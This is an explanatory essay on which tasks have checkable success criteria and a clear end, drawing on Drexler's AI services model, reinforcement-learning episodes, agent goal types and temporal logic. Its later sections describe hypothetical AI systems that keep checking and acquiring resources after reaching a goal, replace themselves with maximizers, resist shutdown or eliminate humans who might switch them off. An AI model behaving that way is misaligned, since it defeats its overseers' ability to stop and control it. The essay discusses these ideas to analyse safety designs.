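# Which Tasks Have Checkable Success Criteria and a Clear End

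## What makes a task bounded?

A bounded task has limits on what counts as its result, how long it lasts and what resources it may use. Translating a document is an example, because the translator is finished once the translation is delivered. Much of the work that people most want done is unbounded. Running a company lasts as long as the company does. Keeping a network secure never ends, because new attacks follow every repair. Advancing a research field has no final result, and researchers in the same field often disagree about which results advanced it.

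The difference matters for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) because the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), building very capable AI as a collection of services that each do a limited job, rather than as one system with its own goals. This works only if practical jobs are limited or people can make them so. Judging whether they are requires knowing what "limited" means, and the word covers several properties that a task can have separately.

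### A test, an end and a budget

A success criterion is a test of whether a task's result is good enough. A termination condition is a rule for when work on the task stops, whether or not the task has succeeded. A budget is a limit on the time, money, computation or steps the task may use.

An ordinary job has a checkable goal, a clear end and a limit on effort, which is probably why people confuse the three. A translation agency wants an accurate text, closes the job on delivery and pays for ten hours. Other work has only some of these properties. A publisher who commissions a novel can write a delivery date into the contract, but there is no test of success that the author, editor and critics would all accept. A monitoring program can check every minute that a server responds, but the job of keeping the server running never ends.

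| | The task has an end | The task has no end |
|---|---|---|
| There is an agreed test of success | Translating a document | Keeping a server running |
| There is no agreed test of success | Writing a commissioned novel | Advancing a research field |

The table omits budgets because any of these tasks can have one. A research field spends its grants each year, receives new ones and continues. Running out of money ends the work only if someone has made that a rule. A task can also have an end without having a budget. The search for a proof of a conjecture ends when someone finds a proof, however long that takes, but no one will find one if the conjecture is false.

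The boundaries between the cells are not sharp. Two competent reviewers may agree about the translation of a contract but disagree about that of a poem. Running a company belongs in the right-hand column, but its row depends on who is judging, since a shareholder may accept profit as the test while an employee or a regulator would not. Network security resembles the server example but is harder to check, because a careful intruder is less obvious than a crashed server. A month without signs of trouble is equally consistent with a secure network and an undetected break-in.

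Machine-learning programmers have built a version of this confusion into their code, with measurable effects. In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent repeatedly chooses an action, observes what happens, and adjusts its behavior to collect more numerical rewards. It practices in episodes, which have a start and an end, and begins afresh after each one. Gym, a library of practice environments whose successor is called Gymnasium, used to mark the end of an episode with a single signal, "done". The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that this signal covered two different events. Sometimes the agent had reached a state that ends the task, such as the goal. At other times, a time limit that wasn't part of the task had run out, and the environment just needed resetting.

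The mix-up spoils learning because the agent works from estimates of the reward still to come. The standard target for such an estimate is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $Q(s', a')$ is the estimated value of taking action $a'$ in the next state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the task has really ended, nothing lies ahead and the target is $r$ alone. If only the clock ran out, the second term has to stay. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for every step that it keeps a machine running, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Running the machine forever is then worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ points. At the step where the clock interrupts, the correct target is $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$. Code that treats the interruption as the end of the task records a 1.

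The mistake was common. On 21 July 2022 the Foundation checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm), and only one handled the difference correctly. Gym's developers replaced the old signal with two, "terminated" and "truncated". They rejected proposals that would have let old programs keep running, because those programs would have continued to ignore the difference without any error to alert their users.

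A time limit can be part of the task, like the final whistle in a football match, or something the programmer adds for convenience. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* calls the first termination and the second truncation, though both are termination conditions in the wider sense used above. The agent must be able to see how much time remains if the limit is part of the task, but it knows nothing about a limit added for convenience. Programmers need truncation most for what the Foundation calls continuing tasks, which have no end of their own. Cutting such a task into episodes makes it possible to practice, but the task itself still has no end, so the correct formula credits the agent with the reward it would have earned after the cut.

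### Drexler's services model

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler observed that existing AI systems mostly perform tasks for somebody, and he argued against picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent that pursues its goals across the whole future. He called a task performed for a client, whether a person or another program, a service, and described services as typically optimized to deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Rohin Shah's 2019 summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, applied the word to the system instead of the task, defining a service as any AI system that performs some task with limits on its results, resources and time, which is now the usual sense of "AI service". LessWrong gives the same definition and contrasts services with agents that pursue open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

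No single service has to be good at everything. The collection as a whole is general, and it includes a service that develops new ones, so a client with an unfamiliar task can have a system built for it. This is why the model's full name is comprehensive AI services.

Translation is a model example of a bounded task. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) described a translation system as a mathematical function that takes in one string of characters and outputs another, then does the same with the next text. Such a system would translate better if it knew more about chemistry, history and human motives, but that knowledge would not make the task any larger. Drexler's report of the same title adds that nobody working on machine translation has a formal specification of what it means to translate. Developers convey the task through training examples, scoring rules and limits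 on resources. A success criterion can therefore be usable without being written down exactly, which helps when bounding less tidy work.

According to Drexler, conventional objectives have limits on their purpose, scope of action, allocated resources and permissible side effects. For the translation of a contract, the purpose might be to produce a French version of this text. The scope of action might include returning that version but not emailing the other party about an unclear clause. The resources might be a few seconds of computing, and the permissible side effects would exclude leaking the contents. Drexler's own example is driving software, which drives particular cars, usually on particular streets.

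The four limits don't include an end point. A night watchman guards one building, for one salary, under orders not to hurt anybody, but the job has no set end. Drexler does include time elsewhere in the report, where he writes of objectives "bounded in space, time, and scope". The omission matters for the harder tasks, since keeping a particular company's network secure can satisfy all four limits and still go on indefinitely.

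Drexler writes that the services model suggests that "essentially all practical tasks are (or can be)" naturally bounded in both scope and duration. This is a strong claim, and the parenthesis matters because it covers tasks that people might have to rearrange as well as tasks that are bounded as people now find them. A task could lose something when it is rearranged to make it bounded.

Drexler calls his support for the claim a "brief sketch". Providing a service is one task and developing the system that provides it is another, and clients need both completed without undue cost or delay. He lists further tasks that support these two: consulting users about what they want, choosing and configuring systems, supplying resources, monitoring quality, pooling data and upgrading. Drexler counts all of them as bounded. This is plausible for a consultation or an upgrade. But monitoring has to last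 as long as the service does, so it becomes bounded only when someone divides it into shifts or inspections. At least one item on the list therefore depends on the weaker half of the claim.

Elsewhere in the report, Drexler is more cautious. After working through the translation example, he expects that a wide range of other tasks can follow the same pattern, but concedes that how wide that range is remains "an open question". The two passages do not strictly conflict, since driving to an address is limited in scope and duration without being much like a function from text to text. But the report gives no procedure for deciding whether running a company is a bounded task. Drexler does argue that AI could automate biomedical research without anyone having to define human welfare, and he puts unconstrained profit maximization by autonomous corporations firmly outside the safe pattern, saying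 it "could engender enormous risks".

Drexler thinks bounded tasks are safer. A capable system whose goal has indefinite scope and duration may have reason to gather resources and protect itself, but he thinks those efforts would be wasted on a task with limits. If important work cannot be bounded, people who want it done will have a motive to build the open-ended systems he hoped to make unnecessary.

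Richard Ngo, an early critic, accepted much of this in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), including that developers can train many services in a way that keeps them bounded. But he doubted that this would work for the system that assigns tasks to the others, which would probably need "arbitrarily long episodes" to carry out and monitor complex plans. Ngo guessed that Drexler would propose building this overseer from bounded services too, and thought the real disagreement would then be about how well such an arrangement competes with an undivided system. That seems right, and it changes the question from whether a large task can be bounded to what is lost by bounding it.

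### Bounded tasks and general-purpose systems

Drexler expected the limits of a task to shape the system that performs it through optimization, which means adjusting something to raise its score on a chosen measure. Developers optimize a translation system by adjusting it to produce better translations. Drexler argued that if the score also drops when the system uses more computing, optimization will remove any ability that does not help with translation, because that ability uses computing without raising the score. Just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers, an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path.

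The most capable AI systems for general use are language models, programs that developers train to predict text, and a single one can translate a letter, write software and plan a route. According to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, even their store of facts emerged as a side effect of learning to predict text. A task such as translation is just as bounded when a language model does it, but users can no longer rely on the system being unable to do anything else. The limits therefore have to come from the assignment: what the user asks for, which tools the model can reach, and when the surrounding program stops it.

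A language model that answers one request and halts is still close to Drexler's translator. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop, in which the model picks an action, such as searching the web or testing a piece of code, receives the result and picks the next action. Drexler said in his talk that the word "agent" has no sharp definition, and that he would use it for a system best thought of as directed toward goals, which does some planning and interacts with the world. Self-driving cars and many other services that people want fit this description, so a system can be both an agent and a service. An agent can also pursue a bounded task, but its loop has no built-in end. Unlike a translation function, which is done when it returns its output, an agent continues until a passed test, a step limit, a person or the model's own judgment ends the run.

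For a time, a language model's context window also limited the size of the tasks it could do. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this as all the text the model can reference when generating a response, including the response itself. It serves as working memory, separate from what the model learned in training, and engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, roughly three copies of *Moby-Dick*, and 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages, for models it doesn't name.

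In the early days of AI chat, users had to start again when the context window filled up. The size of the window acted as a termination condition, though nobody had chosen it as the right moment to stop. Applications now get around the limit by compaction, in which the program asks the model to summarize the conversation so far, replaces the conversation with the summary, and continues. Written notes can also carry information from one conversation into the next, so a new episode doesn't have to start from scratch. Compaction may drop details, which can leave an agent on a long task with an incomplete account of what it has already done.

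## Which goals can be finished, and which can only be kept up?

The kind of goal an agent has determines whether its run can end in a passed test. Programmers were sorting goals this way long before language models, and logicians have worked out exactly which goals can be settled by observing for a finite time.

### Four kinds of goal

*Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) reviewed the kinds of goal that programmers were giving to software agents. An achievement goal is to bring about a state that does not yet hold, such as getting a parcel to an address. A maintenance goal is to keep a state holding, such as keeping a robot's battery charged. A perform goal is to carry out certain actions, whatever the result. Sweeping the floor is a perform goal if the job counts as done when the sweeping is, even if the floor is still dirty. A query goal is to find something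 out.

Perform and query goals work much like achievement goals. A query goal aims at a state in which the agent has the answer, and a perform goal aims at a state in which one of the agent's plans has run to completion. Unlike maintenance goals, all three can be finished.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues model a goal as a plan together with conditions for activating, suspending or dropping the goal. The program checks these conditions against the agent's beliefs, which are its stored record of the world. It drops an achievement goal when the beliefs include either the goal's success condition or its failure condition. Until then, if a plan finishes without success, the program tries another. The program activates a maintenance goal when the desired state lapses and suspends it when the state returns. The goal may be suspended most of the time, but it has no condition for being dropped. A programmer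 who wants it to end has to add one, for example by changing "keep the battery charged" to "keep the battery charged until the robot is back at base".

Requirements engineers, who work out what a planned software system has to do, use almost the same division. In KAOS, a method that Axel van Lamsweerde and others developed in the 1990s, goals follow four patterns: Achieve, Cease, Maintain and Avoid. Cease means achieving the absence of something, as in stopping a leak, which an engineer can finish. Avoid means maintaining that absence, as in preventing leaks, which has to be kept up.

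### When an agent may give up

The usual rule for dropping a goal comes from *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990), which defines a persistent goal as one that the agent keeps until it believes the goal has come true or never can. Rao and Georgeff, in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, describe this as fanatical commitment (BDI stands for beliefs, desires and intentions). They contrast it with relativized commitment, under which the agent may also drop the goal when some other specified condition holds. If the host cancels a birthday party, an agent with a fanatical commitment to buying the cake keeps looking for a bakery, but one whose commitment depends on the party can stop.

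An agent can be too committed to its goals. Braubach and Pokahr's *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals* cites experiments in which agents needed more freedom to change their goals the faster their surroundings changed. The paper favors "open-minded" agents, which can drop a goal for any important reason, over agents that stop pursuing a goal only when it succeeds or fails.

Cohen and Levesque's rule suits achievement goals. For a maintenance goal, the half that lets an agent drop a goal once it is achieved gives absurd results, because the state often holds already when the agent takes the goal on. A night watchman who followed the rule would check that the building was secure and leave. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) gives maintenance goals different exit conditions: the agent maintains a state until it believes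 either that the goal's purpose has expired or that the goal has failed. In one example, a Mars rover keeps its battery above 30 percent whenever it is away from base. The purpose expires when no high-priority scientific targets remain, and the goal fails if the battery stops working. Running out of targets only ends the need for the battery rule and isn't itself one of the rover's goals.

The designer has to supply this exit because "battery above 30 percent" doesn't imply it. Harland and colleagues mention arrival at the base as an alternative, which could end the goal at quite a different time.

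People write similar end conditions into contracts. In *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2021) give the example of someone who promises, for payment, to keep a lawn green until the end of the year. They argue against reading this promise as "the lawn is always green", because a brown patch in July would then break it for good, while the customer expects the gardener to bring the grass back.

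### Repair and prevention

An agent can maintain a state reactively, by restoring it after a breach, or proactively, by acting to prevent a breach it predicts. Duff, Harland and Thangarajah (2006) developed this distinction in *On proactivity and maintenance goals*. For example, a reactive rover recharges once its battery has fallen below 30 percent, while a proactive one shortens today's drive if it predicts that the full distance would leave too little charge.

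Harland and colleagues treat both responses as achievement goals. The agent finishes a repair when the state holds again, and finishes a preventive job when it no longer predicts a breach. They call the maintenance goal "recovery complete" each time this happens, and "permanently complete" only when its purpose expires. Maintenance therefore consists of finite jobs and monitoring for the next one. It also restricts the agent's other finite jobs. If a scientific experiment would drain the battery too far, the rover has reason to suspend or abandon the experiment.

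This is relevant to Richard Ngo's worry that a system assigning tasks to bounded services would itself have to run for arbitrarily long. In reactive maintenance, the process that keeps running can be as simple as comparing a battery reading with a threshold of 30. Proactive maintenance needs a more complex process, because a forecast has to account for the agent's own plans and whatever might disrupt them. Harland and colleagues expect such forecasts to be somewhat unreliable and to look only a limited way ahead. A longer forecast would probably prevent more breaches, but it would also make the permanent part of the system more like the open-ended planner Drexler hoped to avoid.

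### What a finite run can settle

Temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, gives an exact way to distinguish goals that can be finished from goals that can only be kept up. In the most common version, linear temporal logic, a run of a system is an endless sequence of states, so logicians treat a program that stops as repeating its last state forever. A property is the set of runs for which some statement is true. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues write an achievement goal for a state $P$ as $\Diamond P$, "eventually $P$", and a maintenance goal as $\Box P$, "always $P$".

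Anyone watching a real system sees only a finite beginning of a run, called a prefix. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) builds on Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi's distinction between good and bad prefixes. After a good prefix, every possible continuation has the property being checked, so the observer can confirm it and stop watching. After a bad prefix, no continuation has the property, so the observer can refute it.

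"Eventually $P$" has good prefixes, since the goal is met as soon as $P$ happens. It has no bad prefixes, because $P$ might still happen later. "Always $P$" has bad prefixes but no good ones, because a single lapse refutes it and no finite record of success can confirm it.

A help desk's promise to answer every request eventually has neither good nor bad prefixes, because whatever has happened so far, the promise could still turn out to be true or false. Even if one request has been waiting for a year, the staff might still answer it and every later one. A desk with a perfect record might ignore every request from tomorrow on. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) gives this property as one that no monitor can check, and Amjad and colleagues also conclude that monitoring a system for it will never be useful.

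| Goal | Can a finite run confirm it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually $P$ | Yes, when $P$ happens | No |
| Always $P$ | No | Yes, at the first lapse |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | No | No |
| $P$ happens by 31 December | Yes, when $P$ happens | Yes, at the end of 31 December |
| $P$ holds throughout, until 31 December | Yes, at the end of 31 December | Yes, at the first lapse |
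| Every request gets an answer within a day | No | Yes, when one has waited more than a day |
| Every request made this year gets an answer within a day | Yes, by the end of 1 January | Yes, when one has waited more than a day |

A single date is enough to settle an "eventually" or "always" goal. The help desk's promise needs two limits, a time limit on each answer so that the promise can be refuted and a closing date so that it can be confirmed. Both limits must be specific, so "as soon as possible" does not count as a deadline. An encyclopedia article on WordDisk classes a promise to do something within a stated number of steps as an "always" property, but a promise that there is some limit, without saying what it is, as an "eventually" property.

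Reactive maintenance has the same problem as the help desk. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues write it as $\Box(\neg P \rightarrow \Diamond P)$, which means that whenever $P$ fails, $P$ eventually returns. Each breach is in effect a request, and the repair answers it. If a gardener promises only to revive the lawn eventually, the customer can't prove the promise broken, however long the lawn stays brown.

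Computer scientists call "always" properties safety properties, even when no danger is involved, and "eventually" properties liveness properties. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a safety property as one whose every violation happens at an identifiable point and cannot be remedied afterwards. A liveness property is one that can still be satisfied after any finite beginning. This includes both "eventually $P$" and the help desk's promise, so not every liveness property can be confirmed by a finite run. Logicians use a separate term, co-safety, for properties that a finite run can confirm. According to *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021), a monitor for a safety property can report only a violation or no verdict, and a monitor for a co-safety property can report only success or no verdict.

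Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Keep the old system running until the new one works" requires that the old system never fail before the new one works (safety) and that the new one eventually work (liveness). A program is totally correct if it never stops with a wrong answer, which is safety, and eventually stops, which is liveness. These two requirements resemble the success criterion and the end of a bounded task. Programmers prove safety by showing that every step preserves some condition. They can prove that a program stops by finding a quantity that shrinks as the work proceeds and can't shrink forever, such as the number of pages left to translate.

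All of this assumes an observer who knows nothing about the system except what it has done so far. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes a system that runs normally until it signals either an error or an all-clear after which no error can occur. Once the all-clear appears, someone who knows how the system works can confirm that no error will ever occur. Engineers who have an accurate model of the whole system can sometimes check a property against all of the system's possible runs in advance.

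An agent can also use what it knows to refute "eventually $P$", and Cohen and Levesque's rule depends on this. A record of failed attempts doesn't by itself show that a goal is impossible, so an agent that cannot tell a hard task from an impossible one has no grounds under their rule for giving up. It will keep trying until it runs out of budget or a person stops it. When observation is poor, an observer may be unable to refute even "no error ever occurs". In another of Bollig's examples, an error leaves no visible trace, so the observer cannot distinguish a faulty run from a sound one. Someone monitoring a network with an undetected intruder has the same problem.

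### Making standing goals finite

Engineers may promise that an online service will be up 99.9 percent of the time over 30 days, but they seldom promise that it will always be up. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so this target allows 43.2 minutes of downtime, which engineers call an error budget. It limits failure, unlike budgets of time and money, which limit effort. A team with some of its error budget left can risk an update that might break something, and many teams hold back such updates once the budget is gone.

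A promise of 99.9 percent uptime can be checked if it covers a fixed window, such as 30 days. The service fails as soon as its downtime exceeds 43.2 minutes, and otherwise passes by the end of the thirtieth day. The promise allows some downtime because a single second of it would break a promise of "always up" for good and leave the team nothing to aim for. A pass covers only those 30 days, though, and the service still has to run during the next 30. A longer window also allows a longer outage, since 99.9 percent over a year permits about 8 hours and 46 minutes of downtime, which could all fall on one working day.

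A window suits a state that should hold all the time. When work arrives as separate requests, people usually make each one its own task. Nobody can confirm that every request will eventually get an answer, but "this request gets an answer" is an achievement goal. The staff finish it by sending the answer, and if it has a time limit, they can also fail it. The work of a permanent help desk therefore consists largely of jobs that end. Drexler's translation service works the same way, since each text is a complete job even if texts keep arriving forever. Something still has to receive the requests and open the jobs, just as a maintenance goal needs something to watch for the next breach.

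"Maximize profit" fits neither pattern on its own. The goals discussed so far divide runs into those that satisfy the goal and those that don't, but "maximize" only ranks runs by profit, and no amount is enough to finish. Adding a threshold turns it into an achievement goal, such as "Make a million in profit", which the company can confirm on the day the total reaches a million. Adding a date gives it an end. "Maximize this year's profit" stops on 31 December, but nobody can say whether the final figure was the maximum without knowing what the best possible decisions would have earned. "Make a million by 31 December" has both a threshold and a date, so the accounts can show whether the company succeeded or failed.

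### Episodic and continuing tasks

Reinforcement learning has the same split. Episodic tasks, such as games of chess, divide naturally into episodes, unlike the continuing tasks that programmers have to cut up for practice. In an episodic task, the agent can simply try to maximize the total reward in each episode,

$$G = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step.

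A continuing task has no $T$, and the total may be infinite. Suppose that one policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, earns 1 point at every step and another earns 2. Both totals are infinite, so they don't show which policy is better. Discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$, as for the machine that runs forever, gives finite totals of 100 and 200. But discounting also gives the distant future almost no weight, which is odd for a task whose whole point is to go on. The alternative is to compare policies by their average reward per step:

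$$r(\pi) = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h} \sum_{t=1}^{h} \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid \pi]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid \pi]$ is the expected reward at step $t$ when the agent follows $\pi$, and $h$ is the number of steps averaged, as $h$ grows without limit. The two policies now score 1 and 2.

If an agent receives 1 point for every minute that a server is up and 0 otherwise, its average reward is the server's long-run uptime, so an average of 0.999 means 99.9 percent uptime. Unlike the 30-day promise, this target has no date on which anyone can check it. If the server goes down for a month and then runs forever, its long-run average is still exactly 1, because the lost month counts for less and less as $h$ grows. A perfect first year doesn't prove success either, since the server could then go down permanently, which would make the average 0.

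## Does reaching the goal make a capable system stop?

The agent programs that van Riemsdijk and colleagues reviewed drop an achievement goal once the agent believes it has succeeded, and the agent either holds a belief or does not. A system that works with probabilities may be 99 percent sure it has succeeded but never become certain. If it always chooses whatever makes success most probable, it will keep working as long as some action could raise that probability.

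### The agent that keeps checking

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI might not stop after reaching its goal, because it could never be certain that it had succeeded. His example is an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips, which seems to limit how much metal it would use, unlike a goal of making as many as possible. John Danaher's essay for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, quotes Bostrom as saying that a sensible reasoner would "never assign exactly zero probability" to having failed. The AI can check its count only with cameras and counters, which can be wrong. If the goal were at least a million, it could make spares in case it had miscounted, but spares could put it over a target of exactly a million, so it can only count again.

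In *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Kathleen Miles asked Bostrom whether limiting an AI to 100 paperclips a day for ten days would help. He replied that the AI could recount the thousand paperclips or develop a more accurate counter, perhaps one the size of a planet. He said the returns from this extra checking might diminish but would still be positive.

*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) uses the example of the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants to fill a cauldron in the film *Fantasia*. Even with a seemingly limited goal that gives no extra points for extra water, a broom that is 99.9 percent sure the cauldron is full will use any "extra resources lying around" to raise that probability. It keeps fetching water in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim. A better counter could settle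 Bostrom's doubt about the number of paperclips, but no instrument can measure what Mickey meant by "full". The leak matters only if the cauldron has to stay full, which would make filling it a maintenance goal.

Counting paperclips doesn't change how many there are, so a check raises the chance of success only because the system can repair any fault it finds. Suppose the system assigns a probability of 0.99 to having succeeded, and a check would catch nine faults in ten. Checking and repairing then raises the probability of success by $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$, to 0.999. If success is worth 100 points, the expected score (probability times points) rises from 99 to 99.9. If checking carries no deduction, the system continues because it expects to gain 0.9 points. If a check deducts 1 point, the system stops because the deduction exceeds the expected gain.

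In general, another check pays when

$$V \, \Delta p > c$$

where $V$ is the value of success, $\Delta p$ is the increase in its probability and $c$ is the cost of the check. If every check catches nine-tenths of the faults that remain, the gains shrink quickly:

| Check | Probability of success afterwards | Gain if success is worth 100 | Gain if success is worth 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.999 | 0.9 | 90 |
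| Second | 0.9999 | 0.09 | 9 |
| Third | 0.99999 | 0.009 | 0.9 |

If each check subtracts 1 point, the system makes no checks when success is worth 100 points and two when it is worth 10,000. If checks subtract nothing, it never stops checking, because each one still brings a small gain. Bostrom's argument therefore holds only if a check subtracts nothing, or at least less than the tiny gain it brings. The spare resources in Soares's argument meet that condition.

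### Settling for good enough

One repair is to have the AI satisfice, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Danaher describes two ways to build this into the paperclip goal. The first is to accept a range of outputs, such as 800,000 to 1.5 million paperclips. This makes failure less likely, but the AI can still assign some probability to the true number being outside the range. The second is to accept a probability of success of, say, 95 percent rather than certainty.

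In the worked example, the system has already passed that threshold at 0.99, so it doesn't need to check again, but nothing forbids it from doing so. *Mild optimization*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, points out that a plan with a 0.99999999 probability of success also passes a threshold of 0.95. A satisficer that accepts any plan above the threshold might stop after one count or recount for a century. It might also replace itself with a maximizer, since that would probably pass the threshold too, and the maximizer would have no reason to stop.

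A programmer can prevent some of this by making the program halt as soon as its estimate reaches the 0.95 threshold. This usually ends the run, but it doesn't limit what the system does before then. Bostrom objected that an AI might reach the threshold by a method no person would consider reasonable. The estimate may also never reach the threshold. A system looking for intruders in a network it can't observe well could stay at 0.9 indefinitely, so it needs a separate rule for giving up.

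### Charging for time and resources

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. The million-paperclip goal limits only the number of paperclips. Subtracting a penalty for time and resources from the score limits the effort as well, because at some point more work would lose more points than it could gain.

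When success is worth 100 points and the system is 99 percent sure of it, perfect certainty would add just 1 point. All further checking combined can't be worth more than that, so building a planet-sized counter wouldn't be worthwhile under any realistic penalty for using resources. Raising the value of success delays the stopping point but doesn't remove it. With the checks in the table, each tenfold increase adds one more check. With poor checks, the system can take much longer to stop. If success is worth 100,000 points, and each check deducts 1 point and catches only one remaining fault in a hundred, the system makes 230 checks before it stops, compared with three of the checks in the table.

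In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing advanced technology would be irrational because it would delay the delivery. Once the milk arrives, though, the need for speed no longer discourages the agent from checking whether it was really milk, so the agent is back in the situation Bostrom describes. To prevent this, a penalty for further activity would have to apply for as long as the agent runs.

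The penalty for using resources also has to cover everything the agent uses. If the score counts only the computing the owner is billed for, the agent loses no points by borrowing or stealing someone else's computers. In the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, one reader suggested limiting the AI's energy use and specified that the limit should "(somehow)" include all activity under its control, which is the hard part. An energy limit also works differently from a penalty, because a system allowed ten hours without penalty has no reason to stop after five, whereas one that loses points for each hour does.

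### Setting a deadline

A goal can specify when success is measured. Suppose the system scores points for having exactly a million paperclips at noon on Friday. After noon, it can still check the count but can't correct it in time, so checking no longer raises the expected score. In the ten-day example, Bostrom's planet-sized counter would be useful only if the AI could finish it within the ten days, or if the goal rewarded certainty of success as well as success itself. The reading-group guide adds that a short horizon makes long-term investments less valuable than direct work on the problem.

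After the noon deadline, resting and recounting score the same, so a pure maximizer might stop or keep recounting. A small penalty for effort would break the tie in favor of stopping. A program that shuts the system down at noon would also work, provided that the system doesn't interfere.

Whether a capable system has a reason to interfere with a shutdown depends on what its score covers. Soares argued that such a system has an incentive to prevent a shutdown that would lower its score. If the score only covers what happens before noon, a shutdown at noon doesn't lower it. But if the deadline is an outside interruption, like truncation in Gymnasium, and the score still depends on the afternoon, the incentive remains. Even when the deadline is part of the goal, the system has a reason to prevent an earlier shutdown, and it can be uncertain whether its clock is right, just as Bostrom's AI is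 uncertain whether its counter is right.

Deadlines also stop work at the wrong time. If the deadline is Friday, a system that finishes on Tuesday can keep running checks without penalty for the rest of the week, and one that is a day behind schedule stops on Friday with the job unfinished.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different fix, which keeps a system close to ordinary behavior. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her design, the quantilizer. It starts from a distribution $\gamma$ over possible actions, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score and draws one at random from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, whereas a maximizer would pick the highest-scoring action, however bizarre.

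Keeping only the top tenth of the distribution makes each surviving action at most ten times as likely as before. So if $h(a)$ is the harm or expense of action $a$, and is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[h(a)] \le \frac{1}{q} \, \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[h(a)]$$

The expected cost is at most 10 times that of acting according to $\gamma$ when $q$ is 0.1, and at most 100 times when $q$ is 0.01. Suppose one clerk in a thousand would spend a month recounting paperclips. A 0.1-quantilizer based on the clerks' behavior would do so with probability at most 1 in 100. Clerks hardly ever build maximizers, so the quantilizer would also be unlikely to hand the job to one, as a satisficer might.

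Whether the quantilizer stops depends on what counts as a single action. Suppose that after any count, one clerk in ten counts again. If the quantilizer draws a complete plan, such as "recount twice, then stop", the top tenth consists of all the plans with at least one recount. It makes about 1.1 recounts on average, ten times the clerks' average of 0.11, and then stops. If it instead makes a fresh choice after each count, the top tenth contains only "count again", so it never stops. The guarantee allows this, even though clerks would almost never recount ten times in a row, because it applies to each draw separately and the factors of ten multiply.

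MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A quantilizer's behavior also depends heavily on $\gamma$, the base distribution from which it draws actions. If $\gamma$ is based on people who tend to keep working on a finished job, the quantilizer will tend to do so too.

### Drexler's reply

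Bostrom also said, in the interview with Miles, that his AI would want to eliminate humans because they might switch it off. This is an instance of what he calls instrumental convergence, in which agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same subgoals, including survival, more intelligence, better technology and more resources. Drexler credits an early version of the idea to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who remarked in about 1990 that the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could lead to the subgoal of turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery.

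Drexler begins his reply with a condition from Bostrom's discussion, that the agent's final goals "concern the future". He writes that Google's translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is given, so gathering resources for later would be a waste. The paperclip AI's goal limits the number of paperclips but not the time it may spend on them, so it is not a counterexample.

The optimization that he expected to remove a translator's unrelated abilities can also suppress off-task actions, and even "off-task modeling and planning". A system that finishes quickly and with few resources scores better than one that finishes and then keeps counting, so optimization during development removes the second kind. The convergence thesis also applies only to agents situated in the world, and many intelligent systems, such as theorem provers, are not.

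Drexler expects the drives to persist. Self-driving cars avoid destroying themselves, software stays in use by being useful, and AI systems acquire resources by providing services that people value, or by theft and fraud. He calls these tendencies tropisms and attributes them to local incentives rather than to any agent's overall plan. On this view, an economy of AI services could keep accumulating resources even though every task within it ends.

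His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* grants that the usual analysis is often correct for systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals. But he argues that completing an assignment on time and on budget is a bounded goal, and that optimizing for it means using fewer resources.

Gallow offers some independent support for the view that a capable system could stop. He argues that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't think the money is worth the time it would take to get. Assuming that a superintelligence's desires are random, he finds no general bias toward acquiring resources or surviving. He does find a bias toward choices that leave less to chance, which is worryingly similar to a system checking once more that it has reached its goal.

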